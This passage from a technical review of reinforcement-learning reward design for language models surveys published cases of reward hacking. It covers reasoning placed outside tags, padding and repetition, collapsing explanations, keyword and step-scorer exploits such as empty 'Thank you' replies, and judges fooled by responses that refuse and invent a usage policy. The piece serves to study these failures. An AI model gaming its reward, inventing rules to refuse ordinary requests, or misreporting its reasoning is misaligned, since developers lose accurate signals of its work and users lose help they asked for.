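A variant called Dr. GRPO makes a simpler change: it subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how much the right format or the right answer raises a response's advantage in the two groups of four from the start of this discussion, with weights of 0.1 for format and 1.0 for the answer. MO-GRPO has no separate weights, so its format check returns 0.1 instead.

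| Method | Right format, all answers wrong | Right format, mixed answers | Right answer, mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the written weights exactly, which is useful only if those weights were sensible. When Liu and colleagues tried it on the smaller tool-calling model, average accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below GRPO's, and none of the outputs had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since correctness could vary by six points and format by only one. Ordinary GRPO magnifies the format signal when rollouts tie on correctness, but without the division the signal stays small.

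Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does not stop a reward component with a large spread from dominating, because the division scales every component in a group by the same factor. In a test of translation into Chinese, a Llama model produced text in another language 15% of the time before training, 69% after training with GRPO, 71% after GRPO without the division, and 6% after MO-GRPO.

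The case for removing the division is stronger when a learned scorer supplies the reward. If the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, most of the difference between their scores may be noise, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference between responses to another prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses trained with a learned preference score, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

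### Why easy components dominate

A model can still learn the easy part of the reward first under separate normalisation. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, both GRPO and GDPO brought the 1.5B model close to a perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Under GDPO, the model then regained the lost correctness and kept improving, but under GRPO it regained less, and its correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

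Liu and colleagues next tried to make the 7B model put correctness first by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that models often maximise an easy reward regardless of its weight. Their result at 0.25 shows that a low enough weight does matter, but designers have no obvious way to know in advance how low it must be. They had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers.

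Part of the explanation is that when every answer in a group is wrong, only the brevity reward still varies, so any positive weight on it pushes the model toward shorter answers.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. The method was tested on a 7B DeepSeek model that averaged 47.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and 2,212 tokens per response. GDPO cut the length to 487 tokens, but accuracy fell to 42.6%. The paper's method reached 49.9% with 856 tokens, which suggests that GDPO kept rewarding brevity after the responses were already short enough.

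### When equal influence helps the wrong component

Dividing a reward component by its own standard deviation gives it more weight when few responses in the group differ on it. Suppose half of a group of sixteen responses are correct, and fifteen have the right format. After separate normalisation, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, while the right format scores +0.26 and the wrong format −3.87. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted response gets −2.87 and a wrong but well-formatted one gets −0.74. Summing the raw components would have given both responses the same reward. Wang and colleagues show the same effect in an example with four rollouts, where GDPO ranks one response above a more correct one because of its format.

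This extra influence helps if the component is reliable. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used separate normalisation in *BalCapRLa* to balance accuracy, coverage and fluency in image captions, and report better captions than with GRPO. They object that summing scores makes responses with equal totals indistinguishable, but a designer who sums scores has already chosen to treat those responses as equally good. A method that produces more distinct advantages is therefore not necessarily more accurate. If one of the scores is mostly noise, many of the new distinctions will be noise too. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can cause problems when some reward models are less reliable than others.

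Wang and colleagues tested the effect of an unreliable component by setting about 30% of the length rewards to zero, regardless of response length. A model trained with GDPO finished 5.9 percentage points less accurate than with clean rewards, a loss of at least half of what it had gained from training. With their own method, the loss was between 2.1 and 2.7 points. A fault in a side component can therefore undo progress on correctness. Each figure comes from one run, and the test did not include ordinary GRPO, so it does not show that separate normalisation made the damage worse.

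The newer methods differ in which components they give more weight. MO-GRPO gives less weight to components that vary a lot, while Jiang and colleagues give them more, on the theory that variation carries information. All these rules rely on score statistics, but a hacked component can have the same mean, variance and correlations as a sound one. Hu and colleagues state that their normalisation does not correct biased or badly specified rewards.

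For the same reason, better convergence on every component is not evidence that the components measure the right thing. If a check on reasoning gives high marks to stock phrases, a model trained with a more effective method may simply learn to produce them sooner. In a comparison that separates the two problems, Ichihara and colleagues changed the Chinese readability score in their translation experiments to heavily penalise text in any other language. This correction alone reduced GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output from 69% to 1% and raised its win rate against the original model from 33% to 72%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 72% without the correction and 74% with it.

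## Exploiting format, length and structure terms

Developers often choose rule-based rewards because they expect them to be harder to exploit than learned scorers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. But a rule that checks tags, counts words or looks for the parts of an argument measures only surface features of a response, which a model can usually change more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

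### Reasoning in the wrong place

A format check does not test whether the reasoning tags contain any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe six stages in the training of the medical model that gave the one-sentence answer about eye drops. The model first ignored the tags, then wrote wordy reasoning inside them, then concise reasoning. In the fourth stage, it stated its answer at the start of the reasoning section, which became much shorter. In the fifth, it wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag and put only the conclusion inside. When asked about a woman with abdominal pain, for example, it went through the options before the tag and wrote only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" in the reasoning section. In the sixth stage, most of the reasoning moved back inside the tags.

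Misplaced reasoning is mainly a formatting fault, because a reader can still check it. A response that names its answer first may contain no reasoning, or may only justify an answer the model has already chosen. Zhang and colleagues had not seen this behaviour reported in mathematics or coding, and they suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage it because the prompt lists the possible answers. When they penalised early answers, the model used other wordings that revealed the answer. When they penalised wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and early answers became more common.

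*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider range of tricks, found while training a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, several characters either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model must say which is which. The team monitored the model's outputs throughout training and listed seven faults that appeared under its early rules. Some responses skipped the reasoning section, guessed repeatedly, or filled the section by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". Others put reasoning inside the answer tags, returned to thinking after answering, or added irrelevant text to the answer. The seventh fault, giving a correct answer in a form the program could not extract, is an ordinary failure rather than a hack because it loses points.

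The revised rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. Xie and colleagues also recommend placing the opening reasoning tag at the end of the prompt, which makes the format easier to follow and prevents the model from reasoning before the tag. They call the resulting reward nearly unhackable, but their rules also require genuine reasoning, and the regular expressions they describe can count tags but cannot check whether the text contains an argument.

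The stronger evidence for their reward is that the model learned to solve the puzzles. Its average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any in its training set, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%, while a random guess would be right one time in 256. Guessing succeeds far more often on a multiple-choice exam, which may be one reason the medical model kept its shortcuts.

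### Padding and repetition

Longer reasoning gives a model room to check its work and try other approaches, so some designers pay for length. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted their model to think longer about questions it was getting wrong and to be brief about those it got right. With their settings, a response that uses a fraction x of the length limit earns

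1.5 + 0.5 × cos(πx) if the answer is right

−5 − 5 × cos(πx) if the answer is wrong

and a response that reaches the limit earns −10. A wrong answer a quarter of the way to the limit therefore scores about −8.5, and one three-quarters of the way scores about −1.5. If the model cannot solve a question, it can gain 7 points by tripling the length of its response, whatever it writes. The same padding would cost a right answer only 0.7.

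With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. Yeo and colleagues also found that the word "alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach, became less frequent. They report that the hacking was worse when training accuracy was low, as the formula would suggest, because padding raises the reward most for wrong answers. Length alone would not have exposed the hacking, because two models that they trained on correctness alone also wrote longer and longer responses, until many overran the limit and accuracy fell.

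Their remedy subtracts 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that has already appeared in the response. It worked best when the penalty applied only to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. Responses became shorter and benchmark results improved. However, matching exact sequences can't detect a model that repeats itself in new words. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes this behaviour in two small Qwen3 models that were rewarded for long responses and kept returning to the same points in their reasoning.

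A reward can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still encourage harmful padding. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the reward

R = length / maximum length + correctness

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Right answers score between 1 and 2, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. Responses grew as intended, but fewer of them finished before the limit, so more questions went unanswered and accuracy fell. The weighted sum explains why the model would accept this. Using another fifth of the available length adds 0.2 to the reward, while each percentage point of accuracy is worth only 0.02, so the padding pays unless it lowers accuracy by more than 10 points. The researchers found the cause by reading samples and tracking the share of completed responses, which they recommend as a warning sign.

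### Reasoning that disappears

Rewards for brevity can make responses too short to be useful. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) calls this "length collapse" and warns that common length penalties are prone to it. *To Think or Not to Think* gives examples from Qwen3-1.7B.

Reasoning can also disappear when the reward has no length term. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model only for the right final label. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and ended up as a brief or empty remark followed by "True" or "False". *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a more abrupt case. A Qwen3 model was rewarded for correctly labeling the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, its responses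 suddenly grew very long and its rewards dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the label, and the rewards returned to their earlier level.

A developer who watched only the reward would have seen it dip briefly and then recover fully. The length curve showed that the model had stopped reasoning. Since the rewards recovered without the reasoning, it had probably contributed little to the choice of label, which in both tasks was between only two answers. As with the answer about eye drops, the nine-token response is a hack only because the developers wanted reasoning as well as a label.

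### Counting the marks of an argument

Some rewards give credit for signs of careful thought, most simply by counting words or lines. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automatic search to find reward functions for mathematics problems, then audited them. Three of the five best functions counted structural features of the reasoning section without checking the answer. One gave 3 points for any reasoning with at least three lines, which the paper identifies as an obvious target for padding.

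Rewarding such a count does not always cause harm. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* rewarded correctness and the use of words such as "wait", "verify" and "however", counting up to 20 per response. Of the methods it tried for encouraging longer reasoning, this was the only one that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The cap limits what a model can gain by repeating the keywords, and 20 extra words use up little of the available length.

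Results were much worse when Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, left correctness out of the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for the number of citations, legal terms and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. On 320 test questions, the average number of citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 and the number of legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

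Sahoo and Shenk's training logs suggest a simpler explanation for this than the strategic abstention they describe. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens. Responses grew until they reached that limit, leaving no room for the answer, which the prompt asked for at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish this effect from a learned tendency not to answer, and that a test with a higher limit would do so. They also can't tell whether the model's legal ability declined. After training, it was right in 66% of the responses that contained an answer, compared with 56% before training, but only about 35 responses contained one.

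Their attempt to audit the citations shows that another surface check can add little. They checked whether each case name had a plausible form, and every name they extracted from the trained model's held-out responses passed. Establishing whether the cases exist would require searching a legal database.

### A reward for well-formed arguments

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, built a far more elaborate measure of structure. A small language model labels each sentence of the reasoning with its role in the argument, such as claim, evidence, supporting principle, qualification or self-check. The structure score is

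0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

where validity measures how closely each sentence matches an approved role or combination of roles, and coherence compares good transitions, such as evidence to claim, with bad ones, such as one qualification after another. Both parts are averages that run from 0 to 1. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy.

In preliminary experiments, Kim and Yang used this score as the only reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its responses collapsed to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. Under the formula, a two-sentence response that states a principle and then draws a claim from it can earn a perfect 1. The seven models had averaged only 0.59 to 0.75 with their much longer reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Doubts and self-checks usually lower the score, so training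 on it tends to remove them.

Kim and Yang then added a length reward,

(2/π) × arctan(0.2 × number of sentences)

which gives about 0.24 for two sentences and 0.92 for forty. The model now wrote long, well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. They give no figures for either collapse, but the sequence shows the limits of patching one surface measure with another. As Laidlaw and colleagues warned about proxies in general, the structure score's correlation with accuracy did not survive training on it.

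The final version added 2 points for a correct answer. Wrong answers could earn only less than 2 points in total, so a correct answer always scored higher. Kim and Yang report that this reduced both problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.8% before training, 77.9% after training on correctness and length, and 84.7% when the reward also included structure. A structure term can therefore be useful when correctness outweighs it. However, in any group where every answer is wrong, structure and length still determine the advantages.

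### A medical reward with two penalties

Tarek and Beheshti designed their composite reward to stop the two behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had seen in medical questions, early answers and reasoning outside the tags. With their chosen weights, the formula is

R = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × preamble penalty

The leak penalty relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A program embeds the whole reasoning section and a set of stock phrases that reveal an answer, such as "the correct answer is". It finds the highest cosine similarity between the section and any phrase. If this exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity; otherwise it is zero. The preamble penalty is a fixed amount for any response with more than a set number of words before the opening reasoning tag.

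The answer score is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which a model produces when it reasons outside the tags and picks the right letter. If the software gives such a response 1, only the preamble penalty discourages reasoning outside the tags. If it gives 0 or −1, the model must use the correct format to earn anything. According to the paper's prose, a correct answer earns 1, so the calculations below use that value.

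Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the leak penalty can subtract at most 0.5. A right answer with a leak therefore keeps at least 0.5, while honest reasoning that ends in the wrong letter earns 0. Honest reasoning earns more when both approaches are equally accurate, but a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, as in the earlier multiple-choice example. With a threshold of 0.5, leaking earns more if it raises the chance of the right letter by more than 25 to 50 percentage points, depending on the similarity.

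The detector also does not measure whether an answer comes early, because it ignores where in the reasoning the answer appears. One of its stock phrases, "We can conclude the answer is", could properly end an honest argument. The one-sentence response about eye drops contains none of the phrases the paper lists, though an embedding may still recognise it, depending on the threshold.

### Results for Llama and Qwen

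Tarek and Beheshti trained two three-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 medical exam questions from MedQA. They tested each model on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table compares the original models, versions with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and versions also trained with the composite reward. The hacking rate is the share of responses that set off either detector.

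| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, composite reward | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, composite reward | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Qwen's hacking rate fell sharply on both sets of questions, but Llama's results were less encouraging. On MedQA, Llama's hacking rate was lower than the fine-tuned version's but twice the untrained model's. On the unfamiliar questions, it had the highest hacking rate and the lowest accuracy of the three Llama versions. Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the broader knowledge those questions require. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it does not obviously explain why the model wrote more text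 before the tags.

With 200 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. The standard error of a rate p measured on n responses is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 3.4 percentage points for Llama's hacking rate of 36% and 3.2 for the untrained model's 30%. The standard error of the difference between them is √(3.4² + 3.2²), or about 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table below applies the same calculation to the main comparisons.

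| Comparison | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro hacking rate, against untrained | +6 points | −3 to +15 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro accuracy, against untrained | −3 points | −10 to +4 |
| Llama, MedQA hacking rate, against fine-tuned | −5 points | −10 to +0.4 |
| Qwen, MedQA hacking rate, against fine-tuned | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro hacking rate, against fine-tuned | −25 points | −34 to −16 |
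| Qwen, MedQA accuracy, against fine-tuned | +6 points | −3 to +15 |

The results give no sign that the composite reward helped Llama on unfamiliar questions, though they do not establish that it made Llama worse. Qwen's hacking rates are lower by more than sampling error could explain. The calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs, which could be large with only 1,000 training questions.

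Much of Qwen's accuracy gain over the untrained model, from 10% to 40%, probably came from better formatting. Random guessing on four-option questions would be right 25% of the time, so the untrained model must have given many answers that the program could not read or did not accept. The audit in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* found a smaller formatting effect. Accepting answers outside the required tags raised one model's accuracy by 9 points.

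It is also unclear how much of Qwen's lower hacking rate comes from the penalties. Tarek and Beheshti say the fine-tuned comparison models "incorporate RLVR", but describe their training as supervised fine-tuning only. If those models had no reinforcement learning, the lower rate could come partly from rewarding correct, well-formatted answers. A run with both penalty weights set to zero would separate the two effects.

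### Measuring success with the training detectors

The same detectors defined the penalties and measured the hacking rate. A lower rate therefore shows that a model learned to trigger the detectors less often, which it could do by reasoning properly or by giving the answer away in words that the embedding check misses. Zhang and colleagues had already seen their model reword its early answers to avoid a penalty.

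A further test at several detector thresholds suggests that the improvement came almost entirely from less text before the tags, and that the leak penalty contributed little. Without the composite reward, leaks occurred in at most 1% of responses and long preambles in 13%. With it, leaks fell to zero and long preambles to 2%. Either early answers were rare in these models or the detector missed them. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it used the same detector.

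### What the judges and human raters add

Tarek and Beheshti also asked two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, to grade responses to 50 MedQA questions. They report the correlation between the two judges' scores, which does not show whether hacking became rarer. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.62 on the fine-tuned Llama's responses and 0.31 after training with the composite reward. For reasoning quality it was −0.11 and 0.06, and for reward hacking −0.12 and 0.00. With 50 responses, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the last four values are compatible with no agreement.

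One published example casts further doubt on the judges. MedGemma rated a response compliant overall although the response put a paragraph of reasoning outside the tags. The response also diagnosed salicylate poisoning in a patient whose salicylate level was normal according to the question.

In the human survey, 15 participants with college-level degrees but no clinical expertise each compared ten pairs of responses, giving 150 ratings. They preferred the composite-reward model in 74 cases and the other model in 25, found both equally good in 35, and were satisfied with neither in 16. The paper reports that raters chose its model more than five times as often, but 74 to 25 is about three to one. It also reports a chi-square statistic of 13.36, but these counts give about 52. Both values would be significant if the ratings were independent, but the same 15 people rated the same ten pairs,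 and support for the composite-reward model ranged from 3 to 11 raters per pair.

The survey compared the composite-reward Llama with the untrained Llama. The composite-reward model had also been fine-tuned on examples in the required format, which could explain the raters' preference for it even without the penalties. The raters judged format and clarity of reasoning, but without clinical training they could not reliably tell whether the medical content was sound. A comparison with the Llama that had only been fine-tuned, rated by clinicians, would have tested whether the composite reward improved the reasoning.

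## Exploiting step scorers, judges and rubrics

Many developers add reward components that evaluate the argument itself, not just surface features. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. An LLM judge scores the whole response, and a rubric divides that score among criteria that a judge checks one by one. All of these components rely on neural networks, and a model trained against one can learn to produce text that the network overrates.

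### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

A process reward model takes a question and a partial solution and returns a score for the latest step. It learns from solutions with a label on each step. Human annotators supplied the labels for PRM800K, a widely used training set, while other teams estimate them by sampling many ways of finishing the solution from that step. The designer must then turn a list of step scores into a reward. The simplest way is to add them to the reward for a correct answer:

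R = correctness + α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

where each s is a step's score, K is the number of steps and α is a weight.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Qwen2 model on mathematics problems with this kind of reward. The model became less accurate than one trained on correctness alone, and its solutions grew much longer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole response received a total reward of 146.42, while a correct answer adds only 1.

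The scorer had given the emoji step a low score, but any positive score raises the sum. Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a step scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.12 gets −0.38. The second uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. As in potential-based shaping, most of the terms cancel, so padding cannot raise the total without limit. Both remedies made training more stable.

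### PURE's minimum rule

Summing also gives credit to the wrong steps. In reinforcement learning, a step normally gets credit for all the rewards from that point onward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on a nine-step response to a complex-number problem. The paper's alternative, PURE, values a response by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one receives the minimum score, because it helped lead there, and later steps receive zero. The table compares the two rules before any baseline is subtracted.

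| Step | Content | Step score | Credit with summing | Credit with the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preliminary thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Preliminary thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Preliminary thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solution, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solution, lowest score | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
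| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing makes the three thinking steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the two that scored well. A model trained this way learns to think about problems without solving them. The minimum rule doesn't make any step of this wrong solution more likely.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum, which replaces each score sᵢ with

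sᵢ* = sᵢ × exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. The lowest scores get the largest weights, and a small T, set to 0.1 in the experiments, brings the total close to the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum rule and no answer checks, the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a model rewarded only for correct answers. The minimum rule also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn from step scores.

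But the minimum rule only delayed the hacking. Around step 270, the step-based reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for an opening remark can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. In an earlier version of PURE, the baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the model put everything into one enormous step, which left the scorer no separate steps to check.

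Adding known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented the late collapse and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23; on the other four, the three kinds of training averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixture also led by 2 to 3 points on two other base models. But when step rewards were doubled in a run with the mixture, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses, the step scorer did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates.

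### High step scores, wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems using only a process reward model's score as the reward, with no reward for correctness. One of their scorers, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%.

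They then tested how much of the gain depended on wording by rewording the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same, and scoring them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained model, original wording | 0.641 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of this gain (43%), which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. They attribute the remaining rise, from 0.246 to 0.472, to content, but that content was not necessarily correct. A wrong solution can score higher by including more equations or a more elaborate argument, and the near-zero accuracy in training suggests that much of the gain came from such additions.

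Rewording might have lowered the scores by making the solutions clumsier, but in a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. That test suggests style hardly mattered, yet training produced wordings for which it did. The same model also penalized faulty logic only slightly. Inserting a false assumption into a solution lowered the score by 0.15 on average, and swapping the question for an unrelated one lowered it by 0.20.

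The second scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to detect wrong steps, so the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no error to detect. Neither the minimum nor the sum of the step scores requires a response to reach an answer. The minimum favours responses with fewer steps because each extra step could receive a low score, while the sum favours responses with more steps.

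These runs were a severe test because the problems were far too hard for such a small model. It had little chance of earning reward legitimately, and the reward had no correctness term to discourage the exploit. But a correctness term does not always prevent reward hacking. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent trained on step and outcome rewards kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight on the step reward to zero partway through training mitigated this, but the agent's average score was then only slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559).

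### What judges accept

An LLM judge receives grading instructions, the question and the response, and writes a mark. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used marks from 0 to 9 and averaged them, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns 70% probability to 7 and 30% to 8, the response earns 7.3.

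They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models against the small judges. When the small judge gave its score immediately, the familiar pattern appeared, with its scores rising while those of gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the small judge reasoned first, the trained models also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read the responses and found that the models refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The small judges' grading instructions already included a rule against manipulative responses. Using this strategy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A stronger judge can therefore miss the same manipulation as the judge used in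 training.

Judges make simpler mistakes even when their prompt includes the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges, including leading commercial models, sometimes accepted "Thought process:" or "Solution" as a correct response. A judge they retrained to resist such openers almost never accepted them.

A model can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the model produces a type of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. A training step with 256 responses would reward that brace about 6.5 times on average if it made up 4% of the model's responses, but only about 0.5 times if it made up 0.3%. In the 12 main runs where a model learned to exploit its judge, the first trick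 it learned always had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in only six.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, an accepted trick is often one of the few successes in its group, so group normalisation gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data because the original model almost never produced them. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Newer judges are also harder to fool this way. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other 12 strings.

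### When the verifier misapplies a rubric

With a rubric, the judge makes many small decisions instead of giving one mark. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these decisions, divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and third criteria earns 0.7. This reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because the criteria leave out something important.

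In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier (the judge that supplies the reward), and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of judges from three model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference between the verifier's reward and the panel's came from the judges.

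At checkpoints 25 training iterations apart, the researchers looked at criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel judges rejected.

| Domain | Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
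| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credits it gave. Training had concentrated on the cases where the verifier was wrong. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

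Mahmoud and colleagues used another model to explain and classify the 53,447 rejected credits, and found three recurring exploits of similar size. One of their rubric criteria can illustrate all three. It requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

- **Half-met compound criteria (36.0% of cases).** The response states the difference in volume but leaves out the dilution, and the verifier gives full credit.
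- **Implicit content credited as explicit (34.6%).** The response mentions that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier infers the explanation that the response never gave.
- **Loose topical matches (29.4%).** The response discusses changes to the blood in pregnancy, and the verifier accepts the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The grading instructions already told the verifier to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. GPT-OSS-120B, the better verifier, left fewer loopholes but still made all of these types of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both verifiers and changed little during training.

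The panel members are also language models, and they agree with human experts only a little more than the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, does. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with experts' pass and fail labels, the panel members scored 79 to 81 and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, so the exact exploitation rates call for some caution. Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the overall pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

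### The self-internalization gap

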